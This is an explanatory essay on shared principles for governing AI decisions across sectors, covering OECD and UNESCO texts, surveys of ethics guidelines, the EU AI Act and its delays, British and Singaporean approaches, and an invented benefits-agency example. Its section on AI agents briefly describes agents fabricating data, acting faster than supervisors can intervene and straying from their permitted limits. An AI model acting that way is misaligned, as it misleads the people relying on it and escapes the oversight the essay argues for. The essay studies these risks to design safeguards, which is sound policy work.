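# Shared Principles for Governing AI Across Sectors: Transparency, Accountability, Reversibility and Human Oversight

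## What a baseline for AI decisions across sectors consists of

Cross-sector principles for artificial intelligence (AI) are general requirements that a government or other institution sets for every decision an AI system makes or helps to make. They form a baseline that sector rules may add to but not remove. Banks that score loan applicants, hospitals that rank patients by urgency and welfare offices that check claims already answer to different regulators under different laws, and the baseline is meant to cover all of them. A medical regulator could require more checks on a diagnostic tool than the baseline does, but it could not exempt hospitals from the baseline.

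A baseline for AI decisions across sectors could include transparency, accountability, reversibility and human oversight. Reversibility, the ability to undo what a system has done, is the least established of these in official texts, and it matters more as AI systems begin to act on their own.

Many lawmakers have borrowed their definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 governments. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition is broad enough to cover both a plain credit-scoring model and a chatbot. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use it in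 their laws or guidance.

### How a principle differs from a rule

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how to regulate the most advanced AI models, uses driving to illustrate the difference between rules and principles. A rule forbids driving faster than 70 miles per hour on a motorway, while a principle tells drivers to "drive at a reasonable speed". The lawmaker decides in advance what the rule requires, and a speed camera can check compliance almost mechanically. Under the principle, drivers decide what is reasonable as they drive, and an official later judges their decisions case by case. Most real regimes mix rules and principles. For AI, "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while a duty to test a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it is a rule.

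Lawyers often draw this distinction differently. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Rules, Standards, and Principles* (2004) has three categories where the AI study has two. A rule decides a case once the facts are established. A standard leaves more room for judgment but can still decide a case. A principle, in this stricter sense, is something a judge must consider but that cannot decide a case by itself. The stock example is *Riggs v. Palmer* (New York, 1889). Read literally, the statute on wills would have let a murderer inherit from his victim, but the court interpreted it in light of the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. The law does let wrongdoers profit in some circumstances, so this is a principle rather than a rule.

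In this scheme, "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Baseline principles for AI fall between standards and principles because their drafters want them to bind, as a standard does, and to apply across unrelated fields, which Legal Theory Lexicon describes as the particular strength of principles. The ban on profiting from one's own wrong, for example, can apply in contract law, accident law and the law of wills. A duty to explain decisions could likewise apply to both a mortgage refusal and a cancer diagnosis, but a detailed rule written for one, such as requiring a letter with the main reasons within five days, would fit the other badly.

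Principles broad enough to apply across sectors give institutions very little guidance about what to do in practice. An institution told to keep its AI system under "adequate oversight" has to work out for itself what is adequate, and its first interpretation stands until a regulator or a court reviews it. The institution also has an obvious interest in an interpretation that costs little to follow. Much therefore depends on how precisely the drafters define each principle.

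### The four principles

Transparency comes in two kinds. Process transparency means disclosing the rules, data, steps, checks and reasons behind an institution's decision. Outcome transparency means disclosing what the institution decided and with what results, for one person or across many cases. Suppose a bank rejects a mortgage application because of an automated score and tells the applicant only that she was unsuccessful. It has disclosed the outcome in her case but not the process, so she cannot tell whether the score was based on her income or on someone else's debts filed under her name.

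Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Suppose triage software sends a stroke patient to the back of the queue. The hospital refers the family to the software company, the company blames the hospital's settings, and no authority can make either of them explain the decision. That violates accountability even if both publish every technical record they hold, because doing so satisfies transparency but doesn't establish who must answer for the decision.

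Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the effects of an action, including how quickly they can do so and who bears the burden. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its important effects, or if undoing them would be nearly as burdensome as the harm itself. To make reversibility a duty, a baseline has to require institutions to find out how far they could undo a result before the system acts, and to take more care when they could not undo it. An insurer would break this duty if it let a system delete the files of closed claims without keeping a backup or checking whether anyone might still need them, because a customer who later appealed would have lost her evidence.

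Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, approve, stop or correct what an AI system does. With prior approval, the system cannot take an action until a person allows it. With monitoring and intervention, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. For example, a university might use software to accuse students of cheating and have a clerk countersign each accusation. If the clerk cannot open the essays and has no authority to refuse, she can neither understand the accusations nor stop them, so the procedure violates the principle even though it includes a human.

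### Where the principles already stand

Governments have already endorsed most of this baseline on paper. The OECD's ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019 and revised it on 3 May 2024. The OECD calls it the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Non-members may join, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents. The other main text is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO (2021), the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted on 23 November 2021 as a "universal framework" for states, with guidance for public and private bodies. All 193 member states adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*.

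| Principle | OECD Recommendation | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Own heading. People whom an output harms should get information that lets them challenge it | Own heading. People should have access to the reasons for decisions affecting their rights, and to staff who can correct them |
| Accountability | Own heading. Organisations should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable | Own heading. It should always be possible to attribute responsibility to a person or legal entity |
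| Reversibility | No heading. Covers stopping or repairing a system | No heading. Hard-to-reverse effects call for a human decision and a meaningful explanation |
| Human oversight | A safeguard under the human rights principle | Own heading. Includes public oversight as well as oversight by individuals |

On reversibility, the OECD added wording in 2024 to its principle on robustness, security and safety. Mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that systems which risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The clause does not specify who does the overriding, although the OECD's own summary of the revision mentions "human interaction". More importantly, it covers the system but not the effects of its decisions, so an institution can switch off a faulty system within seconds and still have no way to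 recover the money it has already sent.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence addresses the effects of decisions more directly. Paragraph 26 provides that "final human determination should apply" to decisions of life and death and to those whose impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse". It appears under the heading on proportionality and doing no harm, several paragraphs before the one on human oversight. Because the reversibility criterion covers only decisions "understood" to be hard to reverse, somebody has to sort decisions by reversibility beforehand. The paragraph also does not define a human determination, so either a careful review of the file or a two-second click could qualify.

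An earlier official text did make reversibility a principle in its own right. In February 2017, the European Parliament (2017) attached a voluntary code for robotics engineers to a resolution on robots and civil law. The code has separate entries for accountability and for reversibility, which it calls "a necessary condition of controllability". It says robots should have a model of which actions they can reverse and how, so that users can undo the last action or a whole sequence. An accompanying set of instructions for designers covers kill switches. The Parliament therefore distinguished stopping a system from undoing its actions, which the OECD's wording makes easy to confuse.

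Neither the OECD's text nor UNESCO's is law. OECD Recommendations are "not legally binding", though they carry a political commitment and an expectation that adherents will do their best. UNESCO asks states to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis". The wording is also loose. The OECD wants plain explanations of an output "where feasible and useful", and qualifies several other duties as "appropriate to the context". Such phrases help dozens of governments to agree, but a government that copied them into a binding baseline, alongside statutes such as the European Union's AI Act, would have to say who decides what is feasible. UNESCO also concedes that its principles can conflict in practice, for example privacy and explanation, and leaves the balance to case-by-case assessment.

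### Why AI agents sharpen the question

Both Recommendations date from a time when most AI systems in offices produced a score, a forecast or a piece of text, which a person then used. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending messages, changing records or making payments. Definitions vary, and the OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares those in circulation. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also found no consensus. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) instead lists common features, chiefly some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal set by a user.

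The IMDA considers agents in which a language model reads instructions and plans a series of steps. To carry out a step, the agent calls a tool, which connects it to another system such as a database, calendar or payment service. What the agent can do depends mostly on its tools and their permissions. An agent that is only permitted to read a database cannot damage it, but if the agent can also write to the database, mistakes in its reasoning can corrupt the records.

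Mistakes are harder to correct when an AI system acts than when it only makes recommendations. Staff have a chance to reject a wrong recommendation before it is carried out, though they may fail to. A wrong action has already changed something by the time anyone reviews it, and they may not be able to undo all of the change. Mistakes can also compound. The IMDA gives the example of a supply chain agent that invents a stock figure, which causes later steps to order far too much or too little. Agents can also act faster than a supervisor can follow, which makes these problems worse. The International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly warns that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm, according to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

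The IMDA concludes that existing principles such as transparency and accountability still apply to agents but need translating into practice. It also lists the reversibility of an agent's actions as one factor in how risky a use is. That seems right, and suggests that a baseline written only for AI recommendations would miss a growing share of what AI systems do.

### An invented case: the benefits agency

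A worked example makes it easier to compare safeguards. The agency described here does not exist, and all of its numbers are invented.

A public agency pays each claimant €20 a day in benefits. Its AI system screens 100,000 files a year for signs that a claimant no longer qualifies, and proposes suspending payment in 4,000 of them. Of those proposals, 400 (one in ten) are wrong. A wrong suspension that stands costs the claimant €1,500 in arrears, fees and lost housing, equal to 75 days of benefits. If all 400 stood, claimants would lose a total of €600,000 a year.

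The agency could run this system in two ways. As an adviser, the system puts 4,000 names on a list, and nobody loses a payment until a caseworker acts on it. As an agent, it has permission to write to the payment records and stops the payments itself. Both versions wrongly flag the same 400 people, but in the second, a claimant whose case goes unnoticed for thirty days misses €600. The agency can repay that sum in an afternoon, but if she fell behind on her rent and the landlord has let the flat to someone else, the repayment does not get her the flat back.

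The example is simpler than any real agency's situation. It leaves out how many claimants the system should have flagged but missed, and it treats every wrong suspension as equally harmful, though one family might have savings and another might be homeless within weeks.

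## Choosing principles that can hold in every sector

People who call an AI principle "near-universal" may mean that most organisations endorse it, that it applies in every sector, or that people with different moral outlooks can accept it. A baseline needs principles that apply in every sector, because a duty cannot bind hospitals if it makes no sense there. People with different moral outlooks must also be able to accept the baseline if it is to survive a change of government. Endorsement is the easiest of the three to measure, because researchers can count the documents that endorse a principle.

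Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. Consent is a widely supported principle in medicine, but a tax office cannot ask taxpayers for permission to assess them. Almost everyone, whatever their religion or politics, would accept that an autopilot should warn the pilot before it disengages, yet that rule has no use in a bank. Few official texts make reversibility a principle, but it applies across sectors, since anyone can ask whether someone could undo a loan refusal, a drug order or a deleted file. All of UNESCO's member states adopted its Recommendation, which shows that governments endorse the text, but not whether their citizens would accept it or what it would require of an insurer.

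### What the document surveys counted

One of the earliest large counts of the principles in AI ethics guidelines comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019). No database of such guidelines existed, so the researchers collected them from four web pages of links, Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles", and the references in the documents they found. When they stopped adding texts on 23 April 2019, they had 84 documents from companies, governments, professional bodies and others. They tagged the relevant passages and grouped the tags about ethics into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents and responsibility, which included accountability, in 60, but no principle appeared in all 84.

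In *Worldwide AI Ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024) reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries. They merged two public collections, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more. The documents date from 2014 to 2022, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*. Ten researchers read and coded them by hand, and one team member then reviewed all 200 to keep the criteria consistent. They identified 17 groups of principles. Transparency was the most common, and accountability was among the top five.

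A survey by Fjeld and colleagues (2020), which Corrêa and colleagues summarise, came between these two. It covered only 36 prominent documents, partly so that readers could compare them side by side. Fjeld's team sorted the contents into eight themes, including human control of technology.

| Survey | Documents | Transparency | Accountability | Human oversight | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
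| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87% | 71%, counted with responsibility | No category of its own | A tag under justice and fairness |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 94% | 97% | 69%, as human control of technology | No category of its own |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Most common of 17 groups | Among the five most common | No category of its own | No category of its own |

The evidence for transparency and accountability is consistent, but it is weaker than three separate surveys might suggest because their samples overlap. Guidelines from the companies Tieto, Telefónica and Sage, for example, appear in both of the larger surveys. The method also gives a company's short statement the same weight as a text that dozens of governments negotiated. Hagendorff's smaller review, which Corrêa and colleagues also summarise, found that some guidelines were no longer than 500 words.

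It is harder to judge how often documents call for human oversight because researchers categorised it differently. Fjeld's team treated human control as its own category and found it in about two thirds of their documents. Corrêa and colleagues grouped the protection of human decision-making with freedom, democratic values and states' technological independence, so a document could count towards that group without asking anyone to supervise an AI system.

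None of the surveys lists reversibility as a separate principle. Jobin and colleagues placed it under justice and fairness, along with remedy, redress and the ability to challenge a decision. Their sample included the European Parliament's 2017 report on robots and civil law. That report was the basis of a resolution whose code lists reversibility separately, so at least one text with such a principle was probably counted under a broader category. Corrêa and colleagues added a category when an idea came up more than ten times and fitted nowhere else, so reversibility was either rare in their documents or included in another category. On this evidence, a drafter who includes reversibility cannot claim that most organisations already endorse it.

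Even where the counts are high, the documents often use the same word for different things. On transparency, Jobin and colleagues found that some called for organisations to disclose source code, and others the limits of a system, the use of data or investments in AI. The documents rarely defined responsibility or accountability. They variously assigned them to developers, designers, institutions or a whole industry, and differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable. Corrêa and colleagues cite Sage's guidelines, which put some of the responsibility on algorithms. That would defeat the purpose of accountability as a baseline principle, because nobody can fine or dismiss an algorithm.

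### Ten principles for AI agents

Most of the documents in these surveys predate the spread of AI agents. In May 2026, Singapore organised a scientific meeting on AI safety that led to a separate list of principles for agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the meeting's findings, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei, members of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes, academics, and people from civil society groups. Each principle on the list is meant to prevent a known way in which agents go wrong.

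| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent has only the permissions its current task needs |
| Traceable identity | Others can establish which agent acted, and on whose authority |
| Auditability | Records of an agent's actions allow a later investigation |
| Validated deployment | Developers and users know an agent's limits and likely failures before they put it to work |
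| Adversarial resilience | An agent withstands deliberate attacks, including attacks through other agents |
| Multi-agent stability | Errors do not spread and grow among agents that work together |
| Runtime assurance | Operators detect and contain an agent that strays from its limits while it runs |
| Interruptibility | People can stop, pause or reverse what an agent does |
| Legibility | People can follow how an agent reached its decisions |
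| Human oversight | A person reviews consequential or irreversible actions where such review is warranted |

The contributors drew on developers' own documentation as well as research, standards and laws, and they described their findings as exploratory. Their agreement is therefore useful evidence that people who build and study agents see the same problems. It is weaker evidence that the solutions work, and little evidence of what claimants, patients or borrowers would accept.

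Transparency and human oversight have close equivalents on this list, but accountability does not. Traceable identity and auditability help an investigator find out which agent stopped a payment and who authorised it, but neither establishes who must answer to the claimant. Reversibility again has no heading of its own. The list includes the ability to roll back actions under interruptibility, together with the ability to stop an agent.

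None of the ten principles refers to a particular sector, but they are principles for one kind of technology and do not all suit a general baseline. Multi-agent stability does not apply to a bank that runs a single credit-scoring model, and least privilege matters little for a system that only prints a score. A baseline for all AI decisions would need the broader duties, with requirements like these added where a system can act.

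### Agreement without shared foundations

Corrêa and colleagues argue that common standards are hard to write because ethical principles cannot be universalised. This objection would be decisive if a baseline required everyone to hold the same moral theory, but two well-known accounts of political agreement suggest that it does not.

The American philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for when people with different religious or philosophical views support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. He wanted to explain how a free society could stay stable even though its citizens would never agree on religion or on how to live. He contrasted this consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only until it is strong enough to do without it.

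Accountability seems a good candidate for an overlapping consensus. Someone who judges institutions by their results could support it because officials who must explain their errors have a reason to avoid them. Someone who starts from individual rights could support it because they think the state owes a justification to the people it coerces, though the two might disagree about almost everything else in welfare policy. If both still supported accountability when their own party controlled the benefits agency, a government could write it into law with some confidence that it would last.

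That condition is demanding, and counting documents cannot show that anyone meets it. The counts record which principles an organisation published but not its motives, which distinguish a consensus from a truce. Jobin and colleagues mention the suspicion that companies publish ethical principles to avoid regulation altogether. A company that did so would support transparency only while a stricter law remained a threat.

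The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements require less. People agree on a particular result or a modest rule without settling the theory behind it. Judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment can still agree that a particular sentence was too long. Likewise, a libertarian who distrusts the state and a socialist who wants more generous benefits could both agree that an agency should not stop someone's payments without telling them.

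An agreement of this kind would support specific requirements, such as notice before a suspension. It gives much less support for extending them to new cases, because the libertarian and the socialist may disagree about whether a private insurer must give notice too. Sunstein also described the reverse pattern, in which people accept an abstract commitment such as equality but disagree about what it requires. The surveys mostly document this second pattern, with organisations agreeing on the word "transparency" and leaving its meaning to whoever applies it.

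It probably makes sense for drafters to begin with cases. If people with different outlooks agree that the mortgage applicant deserved to be told the reasons and that the stroke patient's family deserved an answer from somebody, the principle can cover what those cases have in common. Their agreement on these cases does not mean they support wording that goes much further.

### Objections to principles for AI

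The most common complaint is that principles are too vague to guide anyone or to enforce. The surveys support this. Corrêa and colleagues judged most of the documents they reviewed superficial and generic about practical application, and only 2% offered practical tools for implementing their recommendations. Jobin and colleagues found that several principles were not linked to any requirement that would put them into effect.

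One reply is that principles are an early stage of regulation. Corrêa and colleagues cite Seger, who defends them as a starting point for debate that can bring a society's cultural context into new rules. Another reply is that law already contains many vague terms. Drivers and surgeons can use "reasonable care" as a guide because courts have applied it to thousands of disputes and can order the loser to pay. Both replies depend on what lawmakers and courts do after the principles are published. But 98% of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed contained guidance without legal force, and only 4.5% contained binding rules, with some containing both. Even among government documents, fewer than one in five proposed anything binding.

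A list of principles can also hide conflicts between them. Jobin and colleagues give the example of bias and privacy. Developers may need larger and more varied datasets to make a system less biased, while protecting privacy means giving people more control over their data, including the power to withhold it. An organisation can publish both principles without saying which takes priority. The researchers found no settled view on which principles should come first or how to resolve such conflicts.

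The four baseline principles conflict too. If the benefits agency published every signal its system uses to detect people who no longer qualify, claimants could check their own cases more easily, but dishonest claimants could learn what to conceal. If a hospital waited for a person to approve each alarm, it would have more oversight, but a patient might die during the delay. General principles cannot settle such conflicts in advance, but their drafters can name the conflicts they foresee and say who decides the rest. That would at least prevent each institution from quietly choosing whichever principle is easier for it to follow.

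These principles come disproportionately from a few countries. Of Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents, 20 came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, while none came from an individual African or South American country. Corrêa and colleagues' larger sample was only slightly more balanced, with 77% of documents coming from 13 countries. The United States alone accounted for 29% of the sample, China for 5.5% and India for 0.5%.

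Some of this imbalance comes from the search. Both teams looked for published guidelines and could only include documents in languages they read. Corrêa and colleagues point to work by Kiemde and Kora on AI ethics in Africa, which describes an active debate in academic papers and national data protection laws. The counts therefore cannot establish worldwide acceptance of these principles, but they also do not show that other regions reject them or lack views on AI. Shared vocabulary can also conceal disagreement. Fjeld's survey gives an example of two documents that could both count as being about privacy. A 2018 Chinese white paper suggested that AI could gather more information about people than they had consented to give, while an Indian discussion paper said the public should understand enough to consent effectively.

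The regional imbalance seriously weakens the claim that people of all outlooks can accept a principle. It matters less for the claim that the principle fits every sector, because a drafter in Nairobi or Toronto can test that directly against local banks, clinics and welfare offices.

Finally, a code of principles may not change how people behave. Counting documents only measures what organisations publish. A direct test would compare decisions made under a code with similar decisions made without one, which none of the three surveys attempted. The lack of practical tools and legal force gives some reason for pessimism. It is also a reason to judge a proposed principle by whether anyone could notice a breach, since an institution has little reason to spend money on a duty it can ignore unnoticed.

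### A test for a candidate principle

These objections suggest four questions to ask of any proposed principle. Can it be stated without terms specific to one sector? Can an institution violate it? Could someone detect a violation? Are its exceptions stated?

A principle that fails the first question belongs in a sector's own rules. One that fails the second is a slogan, such as "AI should serve humanity," which is compatible with nearly anything a company might do. The third question requires evidence that someone outside the institution can obtain. The fourth exposes loopholes such as "where appropriate," which does not count as a stated exception because it lets the institution decide when the duty applies.

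The test only establishes whether a principle is usable. A duty to print every AI decision on blue paper would pass all four questions without helping anyone, so drafters still need a reason to think a principle protects people. The wordings below illustrate how the baseline principles might fare on the test.

Accountability is the easiest principle to apply in every sector. A baseline could require every institution to name, before it uses an AI system, who must answer for the system's decisions and to which authority. The same wording works for a bank and a school. An inspector can ask for the two names, and it would be a violation if either were missing or if the institution had named a software company that denies agreeing to the role. The requirement needs few exceptions, since even an intelligence service could meet it by answering to a closed tribunal instead of a public one.

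A transparency duty might require an institution to tell people affected by an AI decision what the institution decided and its main reasons, early enough for them to challenge it. This duty, too, can be stated without sector terms. If the benefits agency stops a payment and sends no letter, the claimant will notice when the money doesn't arrive. If the agency sends a letter with false reasons, she may never find out, so an outsider would need access to the records to detect the violation. Exceptions take more work to define than they do for accountability, because an agency may have good grounds to withhold a fraud signal or information about a third party. The baseline should list such grounds and require the agency to disclose the rest.

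A rule that every AI action must be reversible would fail because surgeons, ambulance dispatchers and publishers all do things that nobody can undo. The rule must instead require preparation, such as a written record, made before the system acts, of how far the institution could undo the effects. An inspector can easily detect a missing record, but a mistaken one is harder to spot and may require a trial in which staff try to restore a deleted file or a stopped payment. The main exception is an emergency in which delay would cause irreversible harm, though even then the institution can usually prepare the record beforehand for that type of action. Reversibility therefore does fairly well on this test despite its poor showing in the surveys.

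Human oversight needs the most careful drafting, because almost any arrangement that includes an employee could pass as "adequate". A duty to give a particular person the information, time and authority to stop or correct the system would rule out more of these arrangements, including the university's, where the clerk could neither open the essays nor refuse to countersign. This duty can apply across sectors only if it allows different forms of oversight. A card payment system that blocks suspected fraud within a fraction of a second cannot wait for a person's approval, but staff can monitor it and release wrongly blocked payments. The baseline would have to state when monitoring is enough.

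Violations are also hard to detect, because a record of an approval does not show whether the caseworker examined the case. Patterns in the records can help. In the invented benefits agency, one in ten of the system's proposed suspensions is wrong. If the errors fall at random, the chance that 20 consecutive proposals contain no error is about 12% (0.9²⁰), and for 50 it is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). A caseworker who approves 50 in a row has almost certainly approved at least one wrong suspension. An auditor would still have to open the files to learn whether she had too little time, too little information or no habit of reading them.

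## Choosing between one law, existing regulators and voluntary standards

Even a well-drafted principle protects nobody unless someone has the job of interpreting it and the power to act on a breach. Governments have tried three approaches. The European Union has passed one law for AI in every sector, the United Kingdom has published principles for its existing regulators to apply, and Singapore has issued voluntary guidance on AI agents.

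### One law for every sector

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, imposes stricter duties on AI systems whose use could do more harm. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. High-risk uses are legal but heavily regulated. Some are stand-alone systems for purposes listed in the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. Others are safety components of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Chatbots and image generators are subject to lighter duties, so that people can find out that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. Most other systems, such as spam filters, have hardly any duties under the Act. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the large models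 on which other companies build products.

The invented benefits agency's system would be high-risk, because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. The company that built the system would have to manage its risks, document it, build in automatic logging and assess it against the Act before selling it. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists these among the high-risk duties, along with accuracy and human oversight (Article 14). The agency would have to follow the company's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and tell claimants that it uses one. A company that breaches its high-risk duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so the agency might face no fine.

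None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun. The law firms CMS (2026) and Cobalt describe the parts of the Act that the Omnibus left on schedule. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, covers the new bans and the postponed duties.

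| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices, and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, for example for AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
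| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The European Union blamed the late arrival of technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies. These delays show how much a single law depends on other institutions. For instance, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards organisations have to turn such phrases into specifications. A company that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply. Without standards, each company has to interpret the requirements itself.

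A single law can have several enforcers. In the EU, national authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and many of the systems that companies build on their own models. If the benefits agency bought one of these systems, the seller might answer to the AI Office while the agency answered to a national authority.

Gaps arise mainly from the Act's definition of high-risk systems. A product's AI component counts as a safety component only if it could harm health, safety or property, and the Omnibus excludes functions that serve only convenience or efficiency. Even if the Act lists a system's purpose as high-risk, the company can itself conclude that the system poses no significant risk, though it must record that assessment and register the system.

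The exemption for older systems is another gap. According to the compliance company Modulos, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits agency's system was on the market before December 2027, it could run for another 32 months without meeting the high-risk duties. At 400 a year, it would make about 1,070 wrong proposals in that time.

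The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit a duty in the AI Act where a product law already gives equal protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. This is close to how a baseline should work, because manufacturers avoid duplicate paperwork and sector law can replace a general duty only by matching it.

### Principles for existing regulators

The British government set out five principles in a March 2023 white paper: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It did not create a new regulator or a statutory duty to apply them. Its stated reasons were flexibility, agility and encouraging innovation, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, which already raised concerns about inconsistency and issues "falling between the gaps".

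Neither reversibility nor human oversight is among the white paper's five principles. The accountability principle calls for effective oversight of how organisations supply and use AI, but that could mean a board committee that never sees an individual case. The contestability principle is closer to reversibility, since a successful challenge can overturn a decision. But the challenge comes after the decision, when a claimant may already have lost her flat, and the white paper provides for it only "where appropriate".

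In February 2024 the government asked a group of regulators to publish their approaches to AI by the end of April. The regulators mostly matched the principles to powers they already had. Each therefore interprets the principles for its own sector and enforces them only as far as its existing statutes allow. The financial regulator can fine a bank for treating customers badly, whether or not AI was involved, but it cannot fine anyone for breaching the transparency principle alone.

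Relying on existing regulators leaves gaps between their remits. At least 13 British regulators have remits relating to AI and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Suppose an employer's software flags a warehouse worker for disciplinary action without good reason. Where she should take her complaint would depend on whether it concerned data protection, discrimination or unfair dismissal. If she doesn't know that software flagged her, she may not complain at all.

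Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined these problems for over a year, holding ten oral evidence sessions and receiving more than 70 written submissions. In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the committee called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates AI regulation. It especially criticised how easily large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, because those organisations are often less able to find or prevent a fault.

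The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* explains that the bill would apply across all sectors, with heavier duties for riskier systems and bans on some uses. Regulators currently cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. This is probably the strongest part of the committee's case, because even a hospital regulator with excellent doctors on its staff has no authority over the company that trained the underlying model.

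The committee's proposal resembles the EU's law but does not simply copy it. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed* (2026) that no country yet has an approach "that is fit for purpose".

The government has not accepted the main recommendations. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government will keep the existing framework under review, but its response does not commit it to an AI bill or a statutory oversight body. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has separately called for an international agreement on four guardrails, including that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The guardrails are mainly for developers of the most advanced models, so they would give a benefits office or a bank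 little guidance on its own decisions.

### Voluntary frameworks

The IMDA's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, is guidance, not law. Organisations interpret it for themselves, and the IMDA cannot fine them for ignoring it. But they remain responsible for their agents under Singapore's general laws, such as its data protection act. Contracts can also make parts of the framework binding. For example, a bank could write them into its contract with a software supplier and sue if the supplier broke them.

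Guidance is much easier to update than law. The IMDA can revise its framework without going to parliament, and it treats the framework as a living document, inviting feedback and case studies from organisations that use agents. The EU's Omnibus took nearly eight months to go from the Commission's proposal to signature, even with a deadline approaching, and AI agents have changed a great deal in less time.

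Careless organisations are the least likely to adopt a voluntary framework. Such a framework also gives someone harmed by an agent no new right to complain, because it is addressed to organisations. It therefore cannot serve as a baseline by itself. It is more useful for trying out technical requirements, such as limits on an agent's permissions, before a legislature makes any of them binding.

### A treaty waiting for ratifications

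The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its principles cover transparency, oversight and accountability, but not reversibility. Governments that join must put the principles into effect in their own countries, so the treaty could work alongside any of the three arrangements.

The treaty was not yet in force by mid-2026, when only the EU had ratified it. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the signatories include every G7 member, but governments that sign are not bound by the treaty's duties until they ratify it. The treaty takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of which must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU does not count towards those three because it is not a member state.

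Even once in force, the treaty would leave governments considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. They may apply its duties to companies directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Ukraine has chosen the second option, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. A borrower's protection against a bank could therefore differ widely between two countries that had ratified the treaty.

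### How much detail a law should contain

How detailed the binding text should be is a separate question. The best-known economic analysis of it, *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. A rule, such as a speed limit, gets its content before people act. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets it largely afterwards. Rules are usually more expensive to create because someone has to study the problem in advance. Standards are usually more expensive to use because everyone who wants to comply, and whoever later judges them, has to work out what the standard means.

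The number of cases therefore matters a great deal. Lawmakers pay for writing a rule once, but the savings recur every time someone applies it. Similarity matters too, because a rule that suits most cases may be too strict or too lenient in unusual ones. A simple version of the comparison is that a detailed rule is worth writing if

N × (s − p × m) > F

where N is the number of cases before the rule needs rewriting, s is the saving per case, p is the share of cases that the rule fits badly, m is the cost of each bad fit and F is the extra cost of writing the rule.

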